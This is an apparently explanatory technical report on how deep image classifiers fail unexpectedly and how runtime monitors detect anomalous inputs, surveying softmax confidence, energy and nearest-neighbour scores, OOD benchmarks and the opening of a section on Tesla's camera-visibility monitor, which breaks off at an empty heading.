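# Unexpected failures of deep image classifiers: how they are grouped and what each kind means for monitoring

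## Image classifiers, monitors and ways of grouping failures

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and scores each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Developers have trained such networks to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, to name skin conditions and to read traffic signs. The usual research benchmark, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best accuracy on it at close to 91%.

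A single accuracy figure does not show all the ways an image classifier can fail. Classifiers have given confident labels to meaningless noise, lost most of their accuracy on coarsely pixelated photographs, and reached right answers using details unrelated to the label. People have also learned to cause errors deliberately. Engineers try to catch such failures with monitors, which are components that check a classifier while it runs and raise an alarm. Researchers have proposed several ways to group the failures. Grouping them is useful because different kinds need different remedies, as with errors caused by a dirty lens and those caused by a doctored road sign.

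### From pixels to probabilities

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. It repeats the sum for every label, each time with different weights. Georgia Tech lecture slides by Batra include a toy case with four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and three labels. For "cat" the sum is

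$$0.2 \times 56 - 0.5 \times 231 + 0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 + 1.1 = -96.8$$

The weights for "dog" give a raw score, or logit, of 437.9, and those for "ship" give 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95, which omits the ship bias of −1.2). The classifier predicts "dog" because it has the highest logit.

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

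$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence. In the toy example, the logit for "dog" is 377 higher than the next highest, so the other two labels have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁴. Dividing all the weights and biases by 100 gives more manageable logits of −0.97 for "cat", 4.38 for "dog" and 0.61 for "ship", and probabilities of 0.005, 0.973 and 0.022.

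The exponential in this formula magnifies small differences between logits. Doubling the three logits raises the confidence in "dog" from 0.973 to 0.9994, even though the image hasn't changed. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many confident mistakes to the exponential's fast growth. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an image that matches every label badly, but "dog" slightly less badly, can still be classified as a dog with 97% confidence.

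Deep networks put many layers between the pixels and the logits. AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, has five layers that slide small filters across the image, then two layers of 4,096 units each, then a last layer that produces 1,000 logits. The number a unit produces for a given image is its activation. In AlexNet, a unit whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero. Without a step like this, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum of the pixels. The last layer does the same arithmetic as the toy classifier, but on 4,096 activations instead of four pixels.

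### What a fixed list leaves undefined

Training automatically adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the correct labels on a large set of examples. Engineers can check ordinary software against its specification. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that a trained network has no specification, only training examples, so it can learn something different from what its designers wanted without anyone noticing.

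The training examples determine how the network should separate the listed labels from one another, but not how it should treat anything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. A dog looks like neither, but training gave the network no reason to learn what sets dogs apart. If the dog happens to have a feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the network may answer "truck" with high confidence.

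Vision-language models such as CLIP still choose from a finite list of labels, even though they learn from vast numbers of captioned images and the user supplies the list when using the model. The model converts the image and each label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) examine the effect of this limit in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through six such models twice, once with the full list and once with the correct label removed, so that every answer in the second run had to be wrong. Then they looked for a confidence threshold that would separate these forced errors from the correct answers. A threshold loose enough to keep 95% of the correct answers also accepted so many errors that roughly half of the accepted answers were wrong.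 For CLIP, 46% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38% if every answer had been accepted, so the threshold helped little. Adding more labels to the list did not help either, because ordinary accuracy fell.

### Why test accuracy gives no warning

Developers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set of images that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. This accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on new images from that source. A failure counts as unexpected when it could not have been predicted from the test accuracy.

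An image classifier can fail even on familiar images. A network with 76% accuracy mislabels about one photograph in four. Its builders know this, but they can't tell from the accuracy figure which photographs it will mislabel or whether it will give the wrong answers with high confidence.

A classifier's test accuracy can be almost uninformative about its accuracy on images unlike those in the test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 copies performed almost identically on the test set, with a mean accuracy of 0.759 and a standard deviation of 0.001. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 0.197 and the standard deviation rose to 0.024. Copies that did better on the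 test set did not reliably do better on damaged images; the correlations were weak, and all the confidence intervals included zero.

The fall in the mean shows that pixelation hurts every copy, while the wider spread shows that the training data did not determine how each copy would respond, so the differences between copies came from chance. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where one training recipe can produce many networks that test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. They also found it in ten retinal classifiers that differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. The classifiers' results varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. For two of the ten, the match between predicted probability and actual outcome was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly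 different on the fifth, so such a difference could first appear when a clinic starts using a new camera.

### Where a monitor can look

If testing cannot rule out such failures in advance, they have to be detected while the classifier runs. A monitor watches the classifier's inputs, activations or outputs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The response to the alarm is often the weak part. Ferreira and colleagues found that the usual responses in vehicles are to hand control to a human or to brake hard. The human may be too slow, and hard braking on a motorway is itself dangerous.

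Input monitors examine the image before the classifier processes it. Some compare its noise and brightness with those of the training images. Others use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild images like the training ones. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the simpler checks are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting an unknown object in a clean picture. Because an input monitor is independent of the classifier, it is easy to build separately, but it doesn't show which odd images the classifier handles well.

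Activation monitors read values inside the network. One early method records the range of values that each unit in a hidden layer takes during training, and raises an alarm when a new image pushes a unit outside its range. Other methods measure how far the new activations are from those of the training images. Choosing the layer is difficult because there is no agreed rule, and Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods did best on different datasets. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads several layers at once, treats the activations as a signal, and checks for abnormal frequencies. It adds 1.3 million parameters, about 5% of the size of ResNet-50, and uses patterns that do not appear at the output layer.

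Output monitors require the least computation. The simplest raises an alarm when the softmax confidence falls below a threshold, so it misses errors made with high confidence. Another runs several networks and compares their answers, which takes more computation. Neither needs access to the network's internals.

European aviation guidance makes nearly the same distinctions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the input, the output and the "situation representation" inside the model as targets for monitoring, and that only the last lacks established methods.

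Li and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that activations and outputs don't measure what engineers want to know: whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Distance between activations measures how unusual the network's internal description of the image is, and low confidence shows only that the network scores several of the listed labels similarly. A blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog may be entirely familiar and still produce low confidence. To test how much information the activations contain, Li and colleagues gave a simple linear detector an unfair advantage by training it on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. It still could not cleanly separate the two on the harder image sets. This result sets an upper limit for linear detectors that read the layer they used, though Li and colleagues treat it as a limit for any detector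 that reads activations. Monitors that combine several layers do so in the hope that the earlier ones contain more information.

### How to score a monitor

Most monitors produce a number for each image, and an engineer picks the threshold at which that number triggers an alarm. The detection rate is the share of bad cases that trigger the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Researchers often report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 5%.

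AUROC compares monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate across all possible thresholds, and it equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. When Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a monitor that measured distances between activations reached 0.537. The network had never been trained to tell dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped.

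A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to detect the mistakes of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network mislabelled about 5% of the test images, and the AUROC was 0.93. (Average confidence on the wrong answers was 80%, so confidence can be misleading as a probability even when it helps rank images by their risk of error.) If a monitor checks 10,000 such images, 500 of them mislabelled, and detects 90% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises 450 correct alarms and 950 false ones. About two-thirds of the alarms are false, so an operator may soon stop reacting to them. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) cite this alarm fatigue as a reason to insist on low false alarm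 rates.

All of these figures depend on what the evaluator counts as a bad case. Much of the literature counts every unfamiliar image. Ferreira and colleagues argue for counting the images the network labels wrongly instead, because networks often label unfamiliar images correctly and sometimes fail on familiar ones. They report that monitors built on softmax confidence show promise at spotting unfamiliar or altered images but seem to do worse at spotting the network's errors.

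### Published groupings

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorts failures by intent. It is written for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. It lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintended ones, in which a system produces a formally correct but unsafe result. The intentional failures include small alterations to an image and planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off). The unintended ones include failures on fog, noise and tilted images, along with "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered inputs found by searching for ones the system gets wrong. Several entries, such as stealing a model by querying it, don't involve wrong labels. Sorting by intent helps decide whether the security team or the quality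 team should handle a failure, but it is less useful for monitoring because a monitor has access to pixels and activations, not to anyone's motives.

Hendrycks and colleagues group failures by the hazard that someone needs to find. The monitoring chapter of their research agenda has three parts. Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs and novel misuse. Work on representative outputs tries to make a model's stated confidence match its record, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Hidden functionality covers backdoors and abilities that a model acquired without its designers realising. These have very different origins, but both are hard to detect from the model's ordinary behaviour, so someone has to inspect the model. The agenda covers deliberately altered images in its robustness chapter, because an attacker makes them after training, whereas a backdoor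 is inserted during training.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort by the relation between the image and the training data, with attacks as a separate class. Their generalisation errors are wrong answers on images from the same source as the training data. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) errors are wrong answers on images from a different source. Their survey then maps each concern to the places where a monitor can look, with more ticks for better coverage:

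| Where the monitor looks | Generalisation errors | OOD errors | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Activations | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Outputs | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

The ticks are based on a reading of 16 published monitors, not on a common test. Activations lead in every column, though this may be partly because more researchers have chosen to work on them. Only one of the 16, a traffic-sign monitor that combines several checks, covers all three concerns. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that "no single runtime safety monitor" can deal with every risk.

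Mohseni and colleagues had earlier used much the same three classes. Ferreira and colleagues split the middle one, separating objects that are not on the label list from known objects in changed conditions, because the two need different handling. Cleaning up the image may help a classifier recognize a pedestrian in fog, but it cannot add a missing label to the list. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors by operating conditions, training distribution and model scope.

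### A working grouping

The failures examined below fall into four groups:

- Anomalous inputs are images unlike those the classifier's training prepared it for, with no attacker involved. Glare is one example, an object missing from the label list another.
- In-distribution errors are wrong labels for images of the same kind as the training images.
- Unexpected internal behaviour means that the network computes its answer in a way its builders did not intend or know of, whether or not the answer is right. It includes shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label means.
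- Adversarial threats are failures that somebody causes on purpose, either by altering an image (an adversarial example) or by planting a backdoor in the model.

This grouping is one of several possible, and it mixes principles. The first two groups depend on how the image relates to the training data, as in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, and the fourth depends on intent, as in the Microsoft list. The third extends the "hidden functionality" of Hendrycks and colleagues to include shortcuts. It needs its own group because a network that gives the right answer for a bad reason makes no error that the table above would record.

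Grouping failures by more than one principle makes the groups overlap. For example, a failure belongs to two groups when an attacker exploits a shortcut. The group also depends on both the image and the network, since fog is an anomaly for a network trained on clear days but routine for one trained on a foggy coast. The groups may not have separate causes either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that underspecification could unify shortcuts, changes of data source and weakness to attack, because in each case the training data allowed several solutions and the network learned one that its builders would not have chosen.

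## Confident labels for unknown objects and meaningless images

A classifier can label an image as an object with near certainty when the image contains no object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that look to people like television static or abstract patterns. AlexNet labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable images.

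### Evolving an image towards a label

They used an evolutionary search. For each label, the program kept the image with the highest confidence so far. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the altered image scored higher for any label than the image kept for that label, it replaced that image.

The search stored images in two ways. The direct version started from random noise and changed pixel values one by one. In the patterned version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a picture-breeding website had already used this second method to make recognisable pictures.

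The first target was LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Within 200 generations, both versions produced images that people could not recognise as digits but that LeNet classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of direct pixel changes, the median confidence across its 1,000 labels was only 21.59%, although images for 45 labels exceeded 99%. The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as natural photographs.

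Many patterned images contain a fragment of the object the network names. The image labeled "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one labeled "baseball" has red stitching on white. The fragment often repeats across the image, and in many cases erasing some of the copies lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned local details that distinguish one label from another, and little about the overall structure of objects.

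Some of the images also misled networks that were not used in the search. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave 17.3% of the images found using AlexNet the same label as AlexNet did, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. When the search used the averaged outputs of three networks, it still found images for 231 labels with at least 90% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried adding a "fooling image" label and retraining. For the digit network, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because each new search found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website under the new label. It had learned what the software's pictures look like, which doesn't help it detect meaningless images from another source.

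A classifier can assign high confidence to a meaningless image even when nobody has searched for one that fools it. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. This report therefore groups such images with anomalous inputs, even though an attacker could search for one that gets past, for example, a face-recognition camera.

### Why confidence grows far from the training data

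Part of the explanation is geometric. AlexNet uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace a negative sum with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that moving far enough in almost any direction leads to inputs that such a network labels with arbitrarily high confidence.

The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged. As long as no unit switches from one to the other, the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, like the toy classifier with four pixels. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

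Now take an image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a ray from the all-zero image. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave one and come back to it later, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of each label $k$ follows a straight line:

$$z_k(\alpha) = s_k\,\alpha + a_k$$

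If one label has the steepest slope, its lead over every other label grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1. Suppose there are two labels with slopes 0.3 and 0.1 and no constants. At distance 10 the logits are 3 and 1, and the confidence is 0.88. At distance 50 they are 15 and 5, the gap is 10, and the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995$$

At distance 100, the confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. The argument fails only in directions where two labels tie for the steepest slope. Almost no directions have such a tie unless two labels have identical weights throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

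Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfident networks, only moves the effect to a greater distance. With a divisor of 100, the gap in the example reaches 10 at a distance of 5,000 instead of 50.

Real images have a maximum brightness, so they cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to them. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images because some pixel values exceeded the allowed range. After Hein and colleagues cut those values back to the limit, each of the four ordinary networks they tried still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

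Nguyen and colleagues had offered a looser version of the same idea. A classifier divides the space of possible images among its labels, and real photographs fill only a small part of each label's region. An image can lie inside the "starfish" region, far from any boundary and also far from every photograph of a starfish.

Training can remove much of this confidence. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the image that the network labelled most confidently, and trained the network to give every label equal probability on that image. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, without raising the test error. Average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with different objects, stayed at 76.4%.

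A change to the network's design gives a firmer guarantee. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output of a particular form prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the listed labels far from the training data, because the extra output dominates there. Like the noise training, this change deals with inputs far from the training data, so it may not help with a photograph of an unlisted breed of dog, which may be very close to that data.

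### Three scores for unfamiliar images

Engineers usually set the threshold of a monitor for unfamiliar images using only familiar images, so that 95% of them pass and 5% raise false alarms. They can then compare monitors by their miss rate, the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Papers call this rate FPR@95 because they count an accepted unfamiliar image as a false positive. A monitor that guessed at random would miss 95% of unfamiliar images.

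**Softmax confidence.** Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score, the oldest of the three, as a baseline. An alarm on low confidence can work even when confidence on unfamiliar images is high, as long as it is usually higher on familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on random noise was 77%, yet the score separated noise from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.97. The score was weaker when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 for a handwritten-digit network shown printed letters.

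**Energy.** Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

An energy-based detector treats images with low energy as familiar. Suppose one image has logits (10, 0, 0) and another has (2, −8, −8). The differences between the logits are the same, so softmax gives both images a top probability of 0.9999. Energy is the negative log of the sum of the logits' exponentials. That sum is about $e^{10}$ for the first image and $e^{2}$ for the second, so their energies are about −10 and −2. The second image matches every label less well than the first, which raises its energy but doesn't change its softmax probabilities.

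The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the highest logit. For familiar images, the highest logit tends to be large and the energy low, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the correct logit. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits. Experiments have to settle whether that level carries information. On six sets of unfamiliar images, energy lowered the average miss rate of a CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from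 0.909 to 0.919.

Energy also fails on the rays described above. In the example with slopes 0.3 and 0.1, the energy is about −15 at distance 50 and −30 at distance 100, so the input looks more familiar the farther away it moves.

**Distance to the nearest training features.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ignore the logits and use the activations just before them:

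1. Run every training image through the network, record its activations in that layer and scale each list of numbers to length 1.
2. Do the same for the new image.
3. Measure the straight-line distance from the new list to every stored one and sort the distances.
4. Take the *k*-th smallest (*k* was 50 for CIFAR-10) and raise an alarm if it is above the threshold.

Suppose there are only two activations, the training images lie at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and *k* is 1. A new image with activations (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.28 from its nearest neighbour. An image that scales to (−1, 0) is 1.90 from its nearest neighbour and would trigger the alarm. Setting *k* above 1 prevents a new image from passing just because it is close to a single odd training image.

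Sun and colleagues compared scores on one CIFAR-10 network using five sets of unfamiliar images. The average miss rates were 57.7% for softmax confidence, 38.0% for energy and 29.2% for nearest-neighbour distance. The ranking varied between sets. Nearest-neighbour distance had a lower miss rate than energy on house numbers (28.0% versus 54.4%) but a higher one on one set of scene photographs (18.5% versus 10.2%).

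### Very different objects and similar ones

Researchers long tested their detectors on different images, which made the results hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) set up a common benchmark that forbade some earlier shortcuts, such as tuning a detector on the images used to test it. They ran nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and none performed best on every dataset.

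OpenOOD sorts unfamiliar images into "far" and "near". For CIFAR-10 it sorts them by content, so digits, textures and scenes are far, while other photographs of single objects are near. ImageNet's labels are too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this split. Near sets are therefore harder almost by definition for ImageNet, while for CIFAR-10 their difficulty is a finding.

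*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector based on CLIP, a vision-language model, missed far more unfamiliar photographs than handwritten digits. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it missed none of the digits and 37.3% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it missed 0.01% of the digits and 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Newer work has added both easier and harder tests. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) runs OpenOOD alongside OpenMIBOOD, a later benchmark of medical images, and adds an "extreme" group, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet network. For harder cases, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, looked within ImageNet for objects that are not on its list of labels. A relabelling project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without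 a definite label. Annotators checked each of these and confirmed that 655 show an identifiable object that is not on the list. One is a Denison barb, a fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images are unusually hard to tell from real examples of the listed labels because people had once accepted them as such.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks. The table gives the lowest miss rate that any of the 21 achieved for an older network, ResNet-50, and for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight:

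| Unlisted images | OpenOOD group | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | far | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | far | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | far | 33.7% | 21.2% |
| Hand-picked objects (NINCO) | near | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| Related categories (SSB-hard) | near | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 80.2% | 65.0% |

These figures are better than an engineer should expect in practice, because each cell shows the result of whichever detector did best there, and an engineer has to choose a detector before seeing the results.

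For EVA02-L, the near set NINCO has become easier than the far set Textures, partly because Textures contains objects from ImageNet's classes, so a detector that correctly accepts them appears to fail. The miss rate was 9.7% on a sample of Textures without such images. Removing these images from 11 popular test sets lowered the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some failures reported in earlier work were errors in the tests.

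The three scores differ little on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With EVA02-L, softmax confidence missed 70.5% of the images, energy missed 67.2% and nearest-neighbour distance missed 75.3%. With ResNet-50, nearest-neighbour distance missed 91.5% and had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. The best detectors were mostly variants of Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from the centre of each class and allows for their spread. They led by only a few points.

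Vision-language models allow another approach, because they can compare an image with any name. The monitor adds a list of "negative" names to the listed labels and checks what share of the image's total similarity falls on the listed ones:

$$s = \frac{\text{similarity to listed names}}{\text{similarity to listed names} + \text{similarity to negative names}}$$

A low share, computed after exponentiating the similarities as in softmax, triggers the alarm. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the choice of names strongly affects the miss rate. With words from a general dictionary, selected for being unlike any ImageNet label, eight models missed an average of 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants but 74.6% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. With 20 close relatives of each label, suggested by a language model, the averages were 40.4% and 58.6%. The best model with these names still missed 51.3% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared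 with 6.0% when it was given the correct names of the objects in the test.

### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues object that neither outputs nor activations measure whether an image comes from a different source. This objection applies to all three scores, and they argue that no refinement will remove it.

A network can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several labels, so a network has good reason to be unsure about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to distinguish these photographs from objects outside the label set, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which match no label, as about familiar photographs, and the scores separated the two little better than chance.

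It is also hard to know which activations to use. Li and colleagues kept only the activation directions that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set, which raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar images will appear cannot select the directions in advance.

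One remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar images during training. There is strong evidence for this on standard tests. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a large collection of web images, and its average miss rate fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Li and colleagues argue that this works when the unfamiliar images the network meets later resemble those used in training. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it had learned to name. AlexNet's "fooling image" label, which detected the software's style, fits the same pattern. In a separate test, training with unfamiliar images lowered a network's accuracy on altered images of objects from its named classes by more than ten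 percentage points.

The same objection applies to using disagreement among several networks as a warning. Networks disagree when the training data leaves the answer uncertain, so they disagree less as training data is added, but the number of objects in the world that the classifier has no label for stays the same.

A more principled reply is to model the familiar images directly and raise an alarm when a new one is improbable. Li and colleagues point out that this too leaves something out. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image *x* is unfamiliar are proportional to

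$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

and a model of familiar images supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally improbable as familiar data, so a perfect model of that data treats them alike. Yet the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2.

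The same formula also shows a problem with their own proposal to estimate directly the probability that an image comes from a different source. Calculating the numerator requires an assumption about what unfamiliar images look like, and any such assumption can be wrong. No detector can avoid making assumptions about the unknown, even in principle. In practice, a detector's usefulness depends on whether its assumptions suit the place where it will be used.

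Using a larger network is the response with the most evidence behind it. Li and colleagues accept that larger networks with broader training do better, but they found that even DINOv2, a very large one, still had more than 5% error that they attribute to familiar and unfamiliar images having indistinguishable activations. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of unlisted objects that they treat as a hard case, Rozumnyi and colleagues report a lowest miss rate of 64.1% for ResNet-50 and 18.8% for EVA02-L. This large improvement came from changing the network, while the detectors were still used to answer the same kind of question.

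The experiment with the correct names also bears on the objection. Its miss rate of 6.0% means that the model's description of the images contained enough information to separate most unlisted objects from listed ones. The monitor lacked a description of the unknown objects. This supports Li and colleagues on the need to know what to look for, but it weakens the case that the information is missing from the network, at least for models trained on far more than the listed labels. A network trained only on cars and trucks is more likely to lack that information.

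### Consequences for monitoring

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images is most useful when the object belongs to none of the classifier's classes, because every label the classifier can give is wrong. In other cases, the classifier may still label an unfamiliar image correctly, so the value of an alarm is less certain.

Most alarms can still be false when few images show unlisted objects. Suppose that EVA02-L classifies 10,000 images, 100 of which show unlisted objects, and that the monitor's threshold gives false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The 9,900 familiar images then produce 495 false alarms. If the unlisted objects are like those in OpenImage-O, the monitor catches 94 of them, and 16% of its alarms are correct. If they are like those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, it catches 35, and fewer than 7% of its alarms are correct.

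Because the threshold depends only on familiar images, an engineer can know the false alarm rate before the system goes into use, but not the miss rate. Estimating the miss rate requires test images of the unlisted objects that are likely to appear where the system will be used. For a classifier of skin conditions, that means photographs of conditions left off the list. Testing on pictures of textures or plants would give a low miss rate that doesn't predict the rate in the clinic.

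A fixed cut-off on softmax confidence is a poor safeguard against meaningless images, because an image labelled with 99.99% confidence will pass any cut-off that ordinary photographs can pass. An input monitor does not rely on softmax confidence, so it can catch noise that the classifier labels with high confidence.

For objects that resemble those on the model's label list, the results suggest that work before deployment helps more than a better detector. Changing from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cut the miss rate on NINCO by more than 40 percentage points, whereas on Fi-ImageNet-1k the best detector for ResNet-50 beat the second best by about two. Developers can also add the lookalikes they expect as labels, or as negative names if the model accepts text. More than half of the lookalikes that cannot be listed in advance may pass without an alarm, so where a wrong label would have serious consequences,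 a person has to check the confident answers as well as the doubtful ones.

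## Cameras blinded by glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

An image can be anomalous even when everything in it is familiar. For example, when a camera faces a low sun, glare may hide an ordinary car on an ordinary road. Tesla's driver-assistance system has a monitor that is supposed to detect such conditions and warn the driver. After a series of crashes, US federal safety regulators opened an investigation into this monitor.

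### What the monitor is supposed to do

The system, called Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car while a person supervises. It relies on cameras alone to detect vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signals. Tesla had combined cameras with radar until it began dropping the radar in mid-2021. It then developed what the regulator calls a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The software is meant to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver in time to take over. It is therefore a monitor for anomalous inputs, but it checks for poor viewing conditions rather than the unfamiliar objects that the scores in the previous section are used to detect.

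An image classifier labels every image, so an output monitor always has a confidence score to check. FSD, by contrast, has to find the objects in a scene, and if it misses a car, there may be no score for that car. A monitor that checks only detected objects will not notice the missing car, so monitoring also has to check the quality of the camera's view.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) document *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Since the definition depends on the equipment's capabilities as well as the weather, a monitor would have to detect fog and also determine whether it was too thick for these cameras and this software.

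### The investigation from 2024 to 2026

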